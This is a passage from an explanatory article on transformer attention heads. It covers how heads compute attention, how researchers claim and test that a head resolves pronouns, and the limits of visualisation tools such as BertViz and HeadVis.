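# Attention heads with specific functions: anaphora resolution and other roles, and how far they can be identified

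## What an attention head computes and what it means to give it a function

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It moves information between the words of a text. The standard version of the first transformer has 144 heads, and large models have thousands. Researchers often describe a single head by a function, such as connecting pronouns with the nouns they stand for or passing along the previous word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, already described heads this way. It included pictures of two heads "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to.

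A statement like "this head resolves pronouns" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Telling these meanings apart requires some familiarity with the few steps of arithmetic a head performs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the list has 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which several heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Information can therefore pass from one token to another only through attention.

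Each of a layer's two parts computes a result and adds it to the vector, without overwriting what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic call the running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They compare it to a communication channel because every head and every feed-forward network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

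The addition matters to anyone who wants to study heads one at a time. In the 2017 description, a layer strings together the results of its eight heads and multiplies the lot by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing eight separate contributions. The contribution of one head is therefore a definite vector, which an experimenter can compute, delete or swap for another. (Normalisation steps between the layers rescale the total, so the bookkeeping in a real model is messier than a plain sum.)

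The 2017 model was a translation system with two stacks of layers, an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder takes in the whole source sentence, and each position can draw on every other. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, and a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. Each stack has six layers, and each attention block has eight heads. The encoder has one block per layer, for a total of 48 heads. The decoder has 96 because each of its layers has a second block, which draws on the encoder's output. Most later language models, including GPT-3, kept only the decoder, so at each word they can use only the preceding text. BERT, a model family used in much of the early research on heads, kept only the encoder.

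### The attention formula

One line defines the operation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, each with 64 numbers in the base model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, explain these as three roles that the same token plays. The *query* represents the token as the current item, for which the head is collecting information. The *key* represents it as a candidate for comparison with another token's query. The *value* is what the token contributes to the result, weighted by how well its key matches the query. Q, K and V in the formula are tables of these vectors, with one row per token.

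QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of query and key. Each score is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and a large one means a good match. The head divides every score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total for its row, so that every row contains positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers are the *attention weights*, and the full table of them for one text is the head's *attention pattern*. Finally, multiplying this table by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

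A decoder has read the words "The museum lost its" and is about to produce the next word. The calculation in one head at the position of "its" might run as follows, with invented numbers and value vectors of two entries instead of 64.

| Token | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| museum | 4 | 54.6 | 0.83 | (2, 0) |
| its | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| lost | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |
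| The | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 65.7, and 54.6 divided by 65.7 is 0.83. The output at "its" is

0.83 × (2, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 1) + 0.04 × (1, 1) + 0.02 × (1, 0) = (1.72, 0.15)

which is the value vector of "museum", slightly diluted. A plain average of the four would have been (1, 0.5). Only the differences between scores count. "Museum" leads the runner-up by 2, so it gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight, and it would get the same share if every score were a hundred points higher.

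With d_k at 64 the divisor is 8, so the raw dot products behind these scores were 32, 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, "museum" would take all but about a ten-millionth of the weight. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Dividing by √d_k brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would hold back training, because when softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word, a small change to a score barely changes the weights, and training relies on the effects of such small changes.

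A single head produces only one set of weights per token. If the model needs information from both the antecedent of "its" and the word next to it, one head has to average the two, while several heads can keep them separate. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the amount of computation constant, and scored the English-to-German output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. One head scored 24.9, eight and sixteen both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. More heads therefore helped up to a point, but the comparison doesn't show what each head does. They also write of "parallel attention layers, or heads", which is why some texts say that an attention *layer* learned a task when they mean one of the eight heads in a layer.

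### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The formula contains two calculations that one can study separately, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. A head has four learned matrices: W_Q, W_K and W_V, which make the queries, keys and values, and an output matrix W_O, which turns the 64-number average back into 512 numbers so that it fits the residual stream. These matrices only ever act in pairs. Write x_i and x_j for the residual-stream vectors at positions i and j. Before scaling, the score that position i gives to position j is

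x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

and what position i then receives from position j is

A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

where A_ij is the attention weight. The query and key matrices make up the *QK circuit*, which settles where the head attends. The value and output matrices make up the *OV circuit*, which settles what the head writes once it has attended there. In the museum example the scores come from the QK circuit and the value vectors from the OV circuit, with W_O left out to keep the numbers short. McCormick (2025), in notes on the framework, remarks that the output matrix really belongs with the values, and that it is clearer to picture the weights as coming in after it, although in practice software applies them before.

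To show that the split is more than notation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, storing every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the small attention-only models they analysed, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all of these models' nonlinearity comes from choosing where to attend.

The attention weight depends on both positions, but (W_O W_V) x_j depends only on the source, so two words that give "museum" the same weight receive the same contribution from it. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes what they call bugs in one-layer models. For example, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

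A table of attention weights labelled with words may not show what a head is responding to. Above the first layer, a head compares residual-stream vectors, and the vector at each word's position includes whatever earlier layers have added there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (of "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the stream at the "a", and the later head was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08.

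### Anaphora, antecedents and coreference

*Anaphora* is the use of an expression, typically a pronoun, whose interpretation depends on an earlier expression, called its *antecedent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* gives the example "John left. He said he was ill", in which "John" is the antecedent of "he". *Coreference* is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, as "John" and "he" do here.

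Anaphora and coreference overlap, but each can occur without the other. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", the pronoun depends on "every male lawyer", but the two expressions don't refer to any particular lawyer, so this is anaphora without coreference. Conversely, two uses of the full name "Marie Curie" corefer, although a reader can interpret either without the other. Usage also varies between fields. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, follow the engineering custom of counting any expression with an antecedent as anaphoric, including repeated names. It therefore matters whether a head said to "do anaphora" was tested only on pronouns, because repeated names are easier. A head can find them by matching identical words.

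Some pronouns are harder to resolve than others. In "Maryam has a theorem. It is exciting", agreement settles the referent because English uses "it" for things and "she" for women. "It" must be the theorem, and changing the pronoun to "she" would make the referent Maryam. Agreement doesn't help in another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" could be the council or the demonstrators. A reader picks the council because councils are more likely to fear violence, but would pick the demonstrators if the sentence ended in "advocated violence". A head that compared only number and gender could do well on the theorem example but would have no basis for choosing between the council and the demonstrators.

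How well a head can resolve a pronoun also depends on whether it is in an encoder or a decoder. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if the last word is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A decoder processing "it" has not yet reached that last word, so, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, its representation of "it" might reasonably carry something of both nouns. A head that splits its weight between "chicken" and "road" is then doing about as well as it could. The same split would look more like a failure in an encoder, where the whole sentence is available from the start. Some pronouns, such as the "it" in "it is raining", have no antecedent, but the head's weights must still sum to 1, so it will attend to some tokens anyway.

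### Four things that a claimed function can mean

An attention head develops its function during training, without anyone assigning it. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English-to-German model only to predict the German from the English, using about 4.5 million sentence pairs. The training pairs did not label antecedents, and the code did not reserve any head for pronouns. Later language models learn from an even simpler task, predicting missing or following tokens.

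Goals like these put some pressure on a model to handle pronouns. "The museum lost its roof" has "sein Dach" in German, while "The church lost its roof" has "ihr Dach", because "Museum" is neuter and "Kirche" is feminine. A system that cannot connect "its" with the right noun will get some of these sentences wrong. But training rewards only the output of the whole network. It favours any arrangement of heads and feed-forward networks that produces "sein", whether one head resolves the pronoun, twelve do it together, or the model relies on a shortcut. Researchers assign a function to a head afterwards, as a description of what it does, and that description can be more or less accurate.

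Suppose a head, P, in the encoder of such a translation model is tested on 1,000 English pronouns, and its largest weight falls on the antecedent 800 times. The first claim this might support is *correspondence*, which means that a head's attention links words in a given relation more often than simple rules would. If the rule "choose the nearest noun before the pronoun" finds 550 of the antecedents, P's result is evidence of correspondence. If the rule finds 810, P may be a nearest-noun head, in which case the 800 reflects where English writers tend to put their antecedents.

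Even if P passes that test, it can still fail on *content*, the claim that the head copies information about the relation. Suppose the value vector of "museum" in the worked example were (0, 0) and the scores were unchanged. The weight on "museum" would still be 0.83 and the attention pattern would look the same, but the output would shrink to (0.06, 0.15), and none of it would come from "museum". In a less extreme case, P might write the same signal for every noun, such as "a noun occurred earlier", which would not help the model choose between "sein" and "ihr". Evidence on content has to come from the OV circuit or from the head's output. Elhage and colleagues report roughly this sort of evidence. In models slightly larger than those in their paper, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from "nearby words", which helps the model choose pronouns and verb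 forms. But a nearby word need not be the antecedent, so such a head could be useful for pronouns and still do poorly on correspondence.

Suppose next that P does copy the gender of "museum" to the position of "its", but when an experimenter deletes P's output, the translation still has "sein Dach". Perhaps a second head brings the same information, or perhaps no later layer uses what P wrote. Either way, the claim of *dependence*, that the model's behaviour relies on the head's contribution, fails. Establishing dependence requires intervening on the running model, not just inspecting its weights or outputs. The intervention can be *ablation*, which removes the head's output or replaces it with something uninformative, or *activation patching*, which swaps in the activity from a different text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace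 how researchers moved from visualising heads to intervening on them, and call the change a paradigm shift.

Suppose deleting P turns "sein" into "ihr" across hundreds of test sentences. The model then depends on P for pronouns, but pronouns may be a small part of what P does. *Specificity* is the claim that a head does one job and little else across ordinary text. A test set containing only pronoun sentences cannot support that claim because it leaves out any other job P might have. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of lines of text. On ordinary documents, they found that it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split.

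A later one of the four claims can be true of a head even when an earlier one is false. Suppose an earlier head has already copied the gender of "museum" to the position of the word "lost", much as the Zambian features ended up at "a", and P reads it from there. P's largest weight then never falls on the antecedent, so its correspondence score is close to zero, but deleting P still makes the German pronoun wrong.

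## The anaphora heads shown in the 2017 Transformer paper

Vaswani and colleagues show attention heads in three figures on the last three pages of the paper, after the references. All the heads are from layer 5 of the 6-layer encoder. Each figure prints a sentence twice, with lines joining words in one copy to the words in the other that a head gives weight to. A stronger line means more weight.

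The anaphora figure uses a sentence that begins "The Law will never be perfect, but its application should be just". The upper half shows the whole attention pattern of head 5. The lower half shows only the lines from "its" for heads 5 and 6, which run to "Law", the antecedent, and to "application", the noun that "its" modifies. Vaswani and colleagues describe the attention as "very sharp for this word", meaning that the heads concentrate their weight on very few words. A head can attend just as sharply to the wrong words.

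Another figure shows many heads attending from the verb "making" to "more difficult" in the phrase "making the registration or voting process more difficult". This illustrates a long-distance dependency, a grammatical link between words that are far apart. The remaining figure shows two heads whose behaviour "seems related to the structure of the sentence", but the caption does not specify the grammatical relation.

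The anaphora caption cautiously describes the two heads as "apparently involved" in the task. In the main text, where Vaswani and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible side benefit of attention, they write that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". The two claims differ in content as well as confidence. A reader can see that heads differ by comparing their patterns on one sentence, although attending to different places is a little less than performing different tasks. Seeing that one of them resolves anaphora also requires knowing what its pattern is for.

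### The animal and the street

Uszkoreit (2017) gave a better example in *Transformer*, published on Google's research blog on 31 August 2017. He chose coreference because it was notoriously hard for translation systems. He compared "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". "It" refers to the animal in the first sentence and the street in the second.

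A translator working into French must choose whether "it" refers to the animal or the street, because "animal" is masculine and "rue" (street) is feminine, while English "it" has no gender. Lecture slides from the French engineering school Télécom Paris, *Transformers part 1* (2022), give the translations as "il était trop fatigué" for the tired animal and "elle était trop large" for the wide street.

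Uszkoreit reports that the Transformer translated both sentences correctly and that Google Translate at the time did not. He shows the attention from "it" in one of the eight heads between the fifth and sixth layers of an English-to-French encoder. The head attends to both candidate nouns, but more to "animal" in the "tired" sentence and more to "street" in the "wide" sentence. The post shows the weights only as shades of colour.

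Researchers have long used pairs like this to test language understanding. They call them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1970 thesis contained an early version of the city council example. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, recalls that the people refused a permit were originally "the women", and that Winograd's point was about translating "they" into French, where it becomes "ils" if it means the councilmen and "elles" if it means the women.

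The animal pair probably also fails Davis's condition that simple associations between words must not be enough to settle the pronoun in a proper Winograd schema. He rejects a pair about women who stop taking pills "because they were pregnant" or "because they were carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. Streets cannot be tired either. An animal can be wide, but "wide" describes streets much more often. The head's shift may therefore come from matching an adjective with the noun it normally describes. This is useful for many pronouns, but it would not work on Davis's example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too large" or "too small", since either object could be either size.

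The two correct translations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because translation systems have tended to favour masculine pronouns. In July 2016, Davis found that Google Translate, Bing Translate and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French with the masculine "ils", and he could not construct any English sentence that they translated with a feminine plural pronoun. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) describes later tests in which translation systems still favoured the masculine, even for inanimate objects. A system with this bias would get "il" right for the animal without resolving the pronoun, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the single "elle".

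### From a picture to a function

Suppose a reader looks at the line from "its" to "Law" and concludes that the head resolves anaphora. The conclusion depends on several premises that the picture leaves open:

- The line is not a coincidence that somebody found by looking through many heads.
- The head also finds the antecedents of other pronouns, and does so by something better than a crude rule.
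- The head works out the referent, or helps to, and does not merely attend to a noun that earlier layers have already settled on.
- Content and dependence both hold: what the head copies from "Law" helps with the pronoun, and the model uses it.

Calling it an "anaphora head" requires specificity as well.

### Choosing one head out of 48

Imagine that each of the encoder's 48 heads, faced with a pronoun, pointed at one of ten words at random and independently of the others. Any one head would miss the antecedent with probability 0.9. The probability that at least one of the 48 would hit it is

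1 − 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%, and on average 4.8 heads would hit. A researcher who went through all 48 and kept the best-looking one would nearly always come away with a picture of an anaphora head, in a model that had none. The law sentence has 25 words and punctuation marks, which lowers the figure to about 86%, but a researcher who is free to choose the sentence as well can easily make up the difference. Vaswani and colleagues write that they inspected attention distributions and present examples. They don't report how many heads or sentences they looked through.

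Trained heads don't pick words at random, so 99.4% is not the probability that the published picture is a fluke. Because the heads share the residual stream, they tend to pick the same words, as many seem to do for "making". If the 48 heads formed twelve groups of four that always picked the same word, the chance of at least one hit among ten words would drop to 72%. But trained heads also attend to some kinds of words more than others, which can raise the chance. If only ten heads attended to nouns, and each picked at random from the three in the law sentence ("Law", "application" and "opinion"), at least one would pick "Law" 98% of the time.

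The calculation does show that a picture chosen after looking through the heads cannot also serve as a test of the head it shows. Fresh sentences can be used to test it. If a head picked on one sentence then finds the antecedent in five new ones, a head pointing at random among ten words would match that result only once in 100,000 tries. Vaswani and colleagues report no such count, although later researchers have measured pronoun heads over whole collections of text.

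The paper also has no baseline, which is a serious problem for the law sentence. "Law" is the only noun before "its" and the subject of its clause. A head that always attended to the nearest preceding noun, the first noun or the subject would produce the same line as a head that resolved pronouns.

The animal pair is better evidence because these rules can't explain it. Only the last word changes between the two sentences, so both nouns stay in the same places, and they agree with "it" equally well. The nearest-noun rule picks "street" both times, and the first-noun and subject rules pick "animal" both times, but the head's attention weight moves from one noun to the other. Something about "tired" or "wide" must have affected where the head attends.

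However, Uszkoreit shows only one pair, which does not remove the selection problem. Changing a word will probably shift the attention of quite a few heads, for various reasons, and about half of those shifts might favour the right noun by chance. If six heads shifted independently, the chance that at least one favoured the right noun would be 63 in 64. Ten different pairs would be far more convincing. A head that shifted at random would favour the right noun in all ten only once in 1,024 tries, and the chance that any of 48 heads did so would be under 5%.

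Of the four claims, the pictures are evidence only about correspondence. The law sentence supports it weakly, because simpler rules predict the same attention line. The animal pair is better evidence, but only for one head on one pair of sentences.

### What the head adds and whether the model uses it

Uszkoreit writes that the picture "sheds some light on how the network made the decision". But the attention it shows could also be a result of that decision rather than a cause. By the fifth or sixth layer, the vector at "it" has been through several rounds of attention. If an earlier head has already added animal-like features to that vector, a later head that matches similar vectors will attend from "it" to "animal" because the two have become alike.

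The head must somehow receive information about the last word. *The Illustrated Transformer*, a popular online tutorial, shows that as the encoder processes "it" in the "tired" sentence, one head attends mostly to "the animal" and another to "tired". The second head might matter just as much to the outcome, though nobody would call it an anaphora head from its picture. The tutorial also shows all the heads at once and describes the result as harder to interpret. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) later intervened on newer transformers given Winograd schemas. They traced a relatively small circuit of heads that carries information from the word that differs between the paired sentences and so guides which noun the pronoun attends to. On that account, the pronoun's attention to its antecedent comes near the end of a process that involves other heads.

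There is no evidence for or against the content claim, because neither the paper nor the blog post examines the OV circuit or the vectors the heads output.

It is equally unclear whether the translation depends on these heads, because no experiment removed them or altered their weights to see if the translation changed. Pictures of attention are a poor guide to whether a head affects the output. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, modified attention in systems translating from English into German and French. They found that some heads attended to the relevant words but did not influence whether the model chose the right pronoun.

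The model in the paper may not even have needed the antecedent of "its". A German translation would require it, because in "seine Anwendung" ("its application") the stem "sein-" depends on the neuter "Gesetz" (law) and the ending "-e" on the feminine "Anwendung" (application). French possessives, as Davis notes, take their gender from the thing possessed, not the possessor, so a French translation would require only the gender of "application". Vaswani and colleagues trained models for both languages, and the captions don't identify which one the pictures show. The line from "its" to "application" would be useful in either language, but the line to "Law", which is the reason for calling these anaphora heads, would help with gender only in German.

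None of this is much of a criticism of the paper, which was about translation quality and training cost, and whose caption was suitably hedged. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a finding about what the heads are for. Its upper half shows that head 5 has a full set of weights for every token in the sentence, not just "its". The sentence even contains a second anaphoric expression, the "this" in "this is what we are missing", whose antecedent is a whole idea rather than a noun. Vaswani and colleagues comment only on "its", so the figure gives no grounds for thinking that the head is specific to anaphora or that it treats other anaphoric words the same way.

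## How attention is visualised

An attention pattern is a table of numbers, and the common displays are ways of drawing that table. For the four words of the museum example it might look like this, with the last row from the earlier calculation and invented numbers in the others:

| | The | museum | lost | its |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | |
| **museum** | 0.60 | 0.40 | | |
| **lost** | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | |
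| **its** | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Each row represents the token that attends, and each column a token that receives attention. Half the table is blank because tokens in a decoder cannot attend to later tokens. A *heatmap* replaces the numbers with shades, so in the row for "its", the cell under "museum" would be dark and the one beside it, under "The", nearly white. The method is older than the transformer. Belinkov and Glass's survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), reproduces a heatmap from an earlier translation system, with English words in the columns and French words in the rows.

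Some attention patterns are easy to spot in a heatmap. If every token attends to the one before it, a dark stripe runs just below the diagonal, and if they all attend to the same word, that word's column is dark. The top left cell of a decoder's heatmap is uninformative, because the first token can attend only to itself and the weight is always 1.00. If the software scales the shades to the largest weight in each heatmap, an encoder head whose weights never exceed 0.10 can look as strongly focused as one whose weights reach 0.90.

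### Lines between two copies of a sentence

The figures in the 2017 paper use lines instead. Llion Jones, one of its authors, wrote this display for Google Brain's *Tensor2Tensor*, a now-deprecated software library that includes the reference implementation of the transformer. Each head has its own colour, and the user can pick a layer, switch heads on or off, and point at a word to see only its lines. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) reports that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentences, but it bases this only on close inspection and gives no counts.

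Lines work well for showing one word's attention but become too crowded for a whole sentence. The law sentence has 25 tokens, so one encoder head produces 625 lines and a layer of eight heads produces 5,000. Software has to fade some of them or leave them out. In *babi_attention.js*, the code for a similar display in another project, a line's opacity is its weight divided by the number of heads switched on. With eight heads on, a line with a weight of 0.8 is as faint as a line with a weight of 0.1 would be with one head on. When the user points at a word, the code stops dividing, and the same line becomes eight times more opaque.

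*Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a tool for inspecting translation systems, omits the lowest quarter of the attention links at each step to reduce clutter. A fixed threshold can be more misleading. If the software hides every weight below 0.02, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens will seem to attend to nothing.

### The three views in BertViz

Jesse Vig's *BertViz* extends Jones's tool and works with most of the language models on Hugging Face, a public repository. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) demonstrates it on BERT and on GPT-2, an early decoder-only model from OpenAI. BertViz's three views suit different questions.

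The *head view* is Jones's line display, which shows where a given head attends in a given text. Vig used it to examine a pronoun head in GPT-2. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the model continued a sentence beginning "She" as if the nurse were speaking, and one beginning "He" as if the doctor were. In that head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggests that how the model resolves pronouns may encode gender bias.

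As with the animal and the street, a rule based on position cannot explain the shift. But either pronoun could refer to either person, so there is no correct antecedent to score the head against. The picture is equally consistent with a head that matches pronouns with stereotypes and one that identifies the intended person.

Someone who doesn't know which head to look at can start with the *model view*, a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. BERT-Large, the larger of the original BERT models, produces 384 attention patterns for every input, and the grid shows each as a small line drawing without the words. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, where the useful heads connect the two sentences and appear as cross-hatched thumbnails. The thumbnails are too coarse for pronouns, since a line to the antecedent looks much like a line to any other noun. The grid also makes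 it easy to scan every head on one sentence and pick the one that looks best, as in the 48-head calculation.

The *neuron view* shows how a head computes its weights. It lays out the attention formula in columns: the query of a selected token, the key of every token it can attend to, the products of their matching entries, the sum of those products (the dot product), and the weight after softmax. If the query is (2, 1, 0) and a key is (3, −1, 5), the products are 6, −1 and 0 and the dot product is 5, so the match comes from the first entry.

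Vig applied this view to a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the words themselves hardly mattered. Most of the pattern seemed to come from a few entries whose products fell steadily with distance. He proposed changing those entries to control how quickly attention fades, but didn't try it.

All three views leave out the OV circuit, so they would look the same even if the value vector of "museum" were zero. Vig lists the visualisation of value vectors as future work.

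### From one sentence to many

Vig also found GPT-2 heads that seemed to pick out list items, verbs and acronyms. He writes that they behaved similarly on other inputs, again without counts. Counting requires a corpus, a large collection of texts. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia through the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 144 heads, and used an automatic parser to label the grammar. Their main measures all have the same form:

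Σ A_ij · m(i, j) / Σ A_ij

A_ij is the attention weight, as before, and both sums run over all pairs of tokens i and j in all sentences. For the share of a head's attention that goes to nouns, m is 1 when token j is a noun and 0 otherwise. For grammatical links, m is 1 when the parser finds a *dependency* between the two tokens, such as the one between a verb and its subject. For the average distance, m is the number of positions between the tokens.

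One head gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the average share. Vig and Belinkov also drew these results as heatmaps, but here each cell represents a head and its shade represents an average over the corpus. The scale differs between parts of speech, so the same shade can represent quite different shares in two heatmaps.

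A head can score high on the measure of grammatical links without responding to grammar. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attends to the previous token. In this corpus 42% of neighbouring tokens have a dependency between them, so any head that always attended to the previous token would get that score. Vig and Belinkov caught this because they also measured how much each head's attention varied from sentence to sentence, and this head's barely varied.

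Averaging a head's attention over a corpus can also hide a function it performs rarely. Suppose 4% of the tokens are pronouns, and a head links each one to its antecedent but spreads its attention evenly for all other tokens. At most 4% of its attention goes to resolving pronouns, so in the average the head will appear to have no particular function.

The figures also leave out attention to the first token, which seemed to be the default target when nothing else was relevant. The first token received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% for some heads, so the scores for those heads describe less than 3% of their attention.

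To find rarer patterns, Vig and Belinkov ranked 100,000 sentences for each head by the largest single attention weight the head gave in each sentence. In the top sentences for one head, acronyms attended to the phrases they abbreviate. In those for another, a comma attended to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". The sentences where a head's weights are largest may not show how it behaves in the thousands ranked lower, and even in the top sentences most heads had more than one type of pattern.

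Other tools let a user search a corpus or see much of it at once. exBERT retrieves matches for a user's input from an annotated set of texts, and the annotations can suggest what a head's targets have in common. *AttentionViz* (2023) puts the queries and keys from many texts on a single map for each head, and can show the maps for all 144 heads of a model in a grid. A search function highlights where a token lies in each map.

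If a head's pronoun queries lie close to its noun keys on such a map, the head probably tends to attend from pronouns to nouns. This is only a rough guide, because the map reduces vectors with dozens of entries to two or three dimensions. The map is also the wrong sort of evidence for anaphora resolution, which means linking a pronoun to a particular noun in the same text, because it combines nouns from different texts.

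### HeadVis

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, is a current example of a tool built around a corpus. It opens on a scatter plot of heads, and the user chooses the layer or one of several metrics for each axis. One metric is for *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The score is the average attention weight a head gives to such pairs of tokens in ordinary text. Heads with extreme scores are good candidates for a closer look, but each metric covers only the behaviour it defines. The induction score, for example, requires identical tokens, so it does not track heads that do much the same thing with rhymes or translations.

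When a user selects a head, the display shows passages from the corpus in ten bands, ordered from strongest to weakest by the largest attention weight in each passage. The user can then check whether a pattern in the top band continues in the lower ones. The display shades each token by the largest weight it gives to any one token, and pointing at a token shows where its attention goes. Thresholds remain a problem, because the instructions in Luger and colleagues' code repository recommend storing only the largest weights to keep the files small.

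HeadVis also plots a head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It uses the token pairs for which the head writes the largest vectors. Separate clusters may mean that the head has separate functions. Luger and colleagues use the plots only to generate hypotheses, because clusters can differ in ways that don't affect attention, and functions that overlap on the plot may be separate in dimensions it leaves out.

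The displays described so far label each position only with its word, which would hide the Zambian features at "a". HeadVis addresses this with *attributions*. A separately trained network rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of *features*, which are directions that researchers label by looking at the texts where they are active. If x_i is roughly Σ a_m f_m and x_j is roughly Σ b_n f_n, where the f's are features and the a's and b's are their strengths, then the score before scaling is roughly

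Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n f_mᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) f_n

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In a poem where "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream", the pair that contributed most was a feature for the vowel sound and a feature for a line break after that sound. A similar sum breaks down the OV circuit's output.

Each attribution explains a single attention score, so a general rule may not follow from several of them. Attributions for the head that connects the two tokens of a year were consistent with it covering every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. An attention weight also depends on every other score in its row. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B, and Luger and colleagues point out that studying single links would miss this.

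### Chosen sentences and ordinary text

The head from the Zambia example looks like a specialist on one set of texts, but its role is hard to describe on another. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Anyone who saw only these sentences would reasonably conclude that the head finds the odd one out.

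The pattern was much less clear in passages from the corpus. Some passages had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and many were hard to classify. Luger and colleagues concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% is strong evidence about sentences of that form, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text the description covers.

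The open-source release leaves out two functions that the researchers used on this head. One lets a user type in a sentence and see the head's attention on it. The other ranks all the heads in a model by the weight they give to a chosen pair of tokens, which is how the researchers traced the Zambian features at "a" to an earlier head. The release contains the interface and outlines of the programs that prepare the data and handle live requests, which users have to complete for their own model. The outlines include a place for typed sentences, so users can restore that function, but no place for ranking heads. Attributions also need a trained set of features.

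Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a version that needs no such work. It is on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, and covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The precomputed examples all come from one version of the Pile, a collection of text, so they may not show functions that a head performs only on other kinds of text.

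## Measuring whether a head links pronouns to their antecedents

To measure how often a head links pronouns to their antecedents, researchers need texts in which someone has marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. They run the model on these texts and count how many pronouns the head attends from to a marked antecedent.

### Antecedent selection accuracy

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) call this count *antecedent selection accuracy*, the percentage of expressions for which the head's largest attention weight falls on a true antecedent. In the museum example, the head gives "museum" a weight of 0.83 from "its", which counts as a hit. A weight of 0.35 would also have counted if no other word had received more.

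The same head can get quite different scores depending on how the researcher counts successes. It is harder for a head to succeed if the antecedent must get more attention than every other word in the text than if it must only get more than one rival name, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The score also depends on which antecedents the researcher accepts. In "Maria said she would ring when she arrived", the second "she" has two antecedents, "Maria" and the first "she". If either is accepted, a head that only attends to earlier copies of the same word is counted as correct.

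The score also needs to be compared with those of simple rules on the same texts. Common baselines are to pick the nearest mention (any expression that refers to something), the last noun before the pronoun, or the first noun in the sentence.

### Attention to the previous sentence

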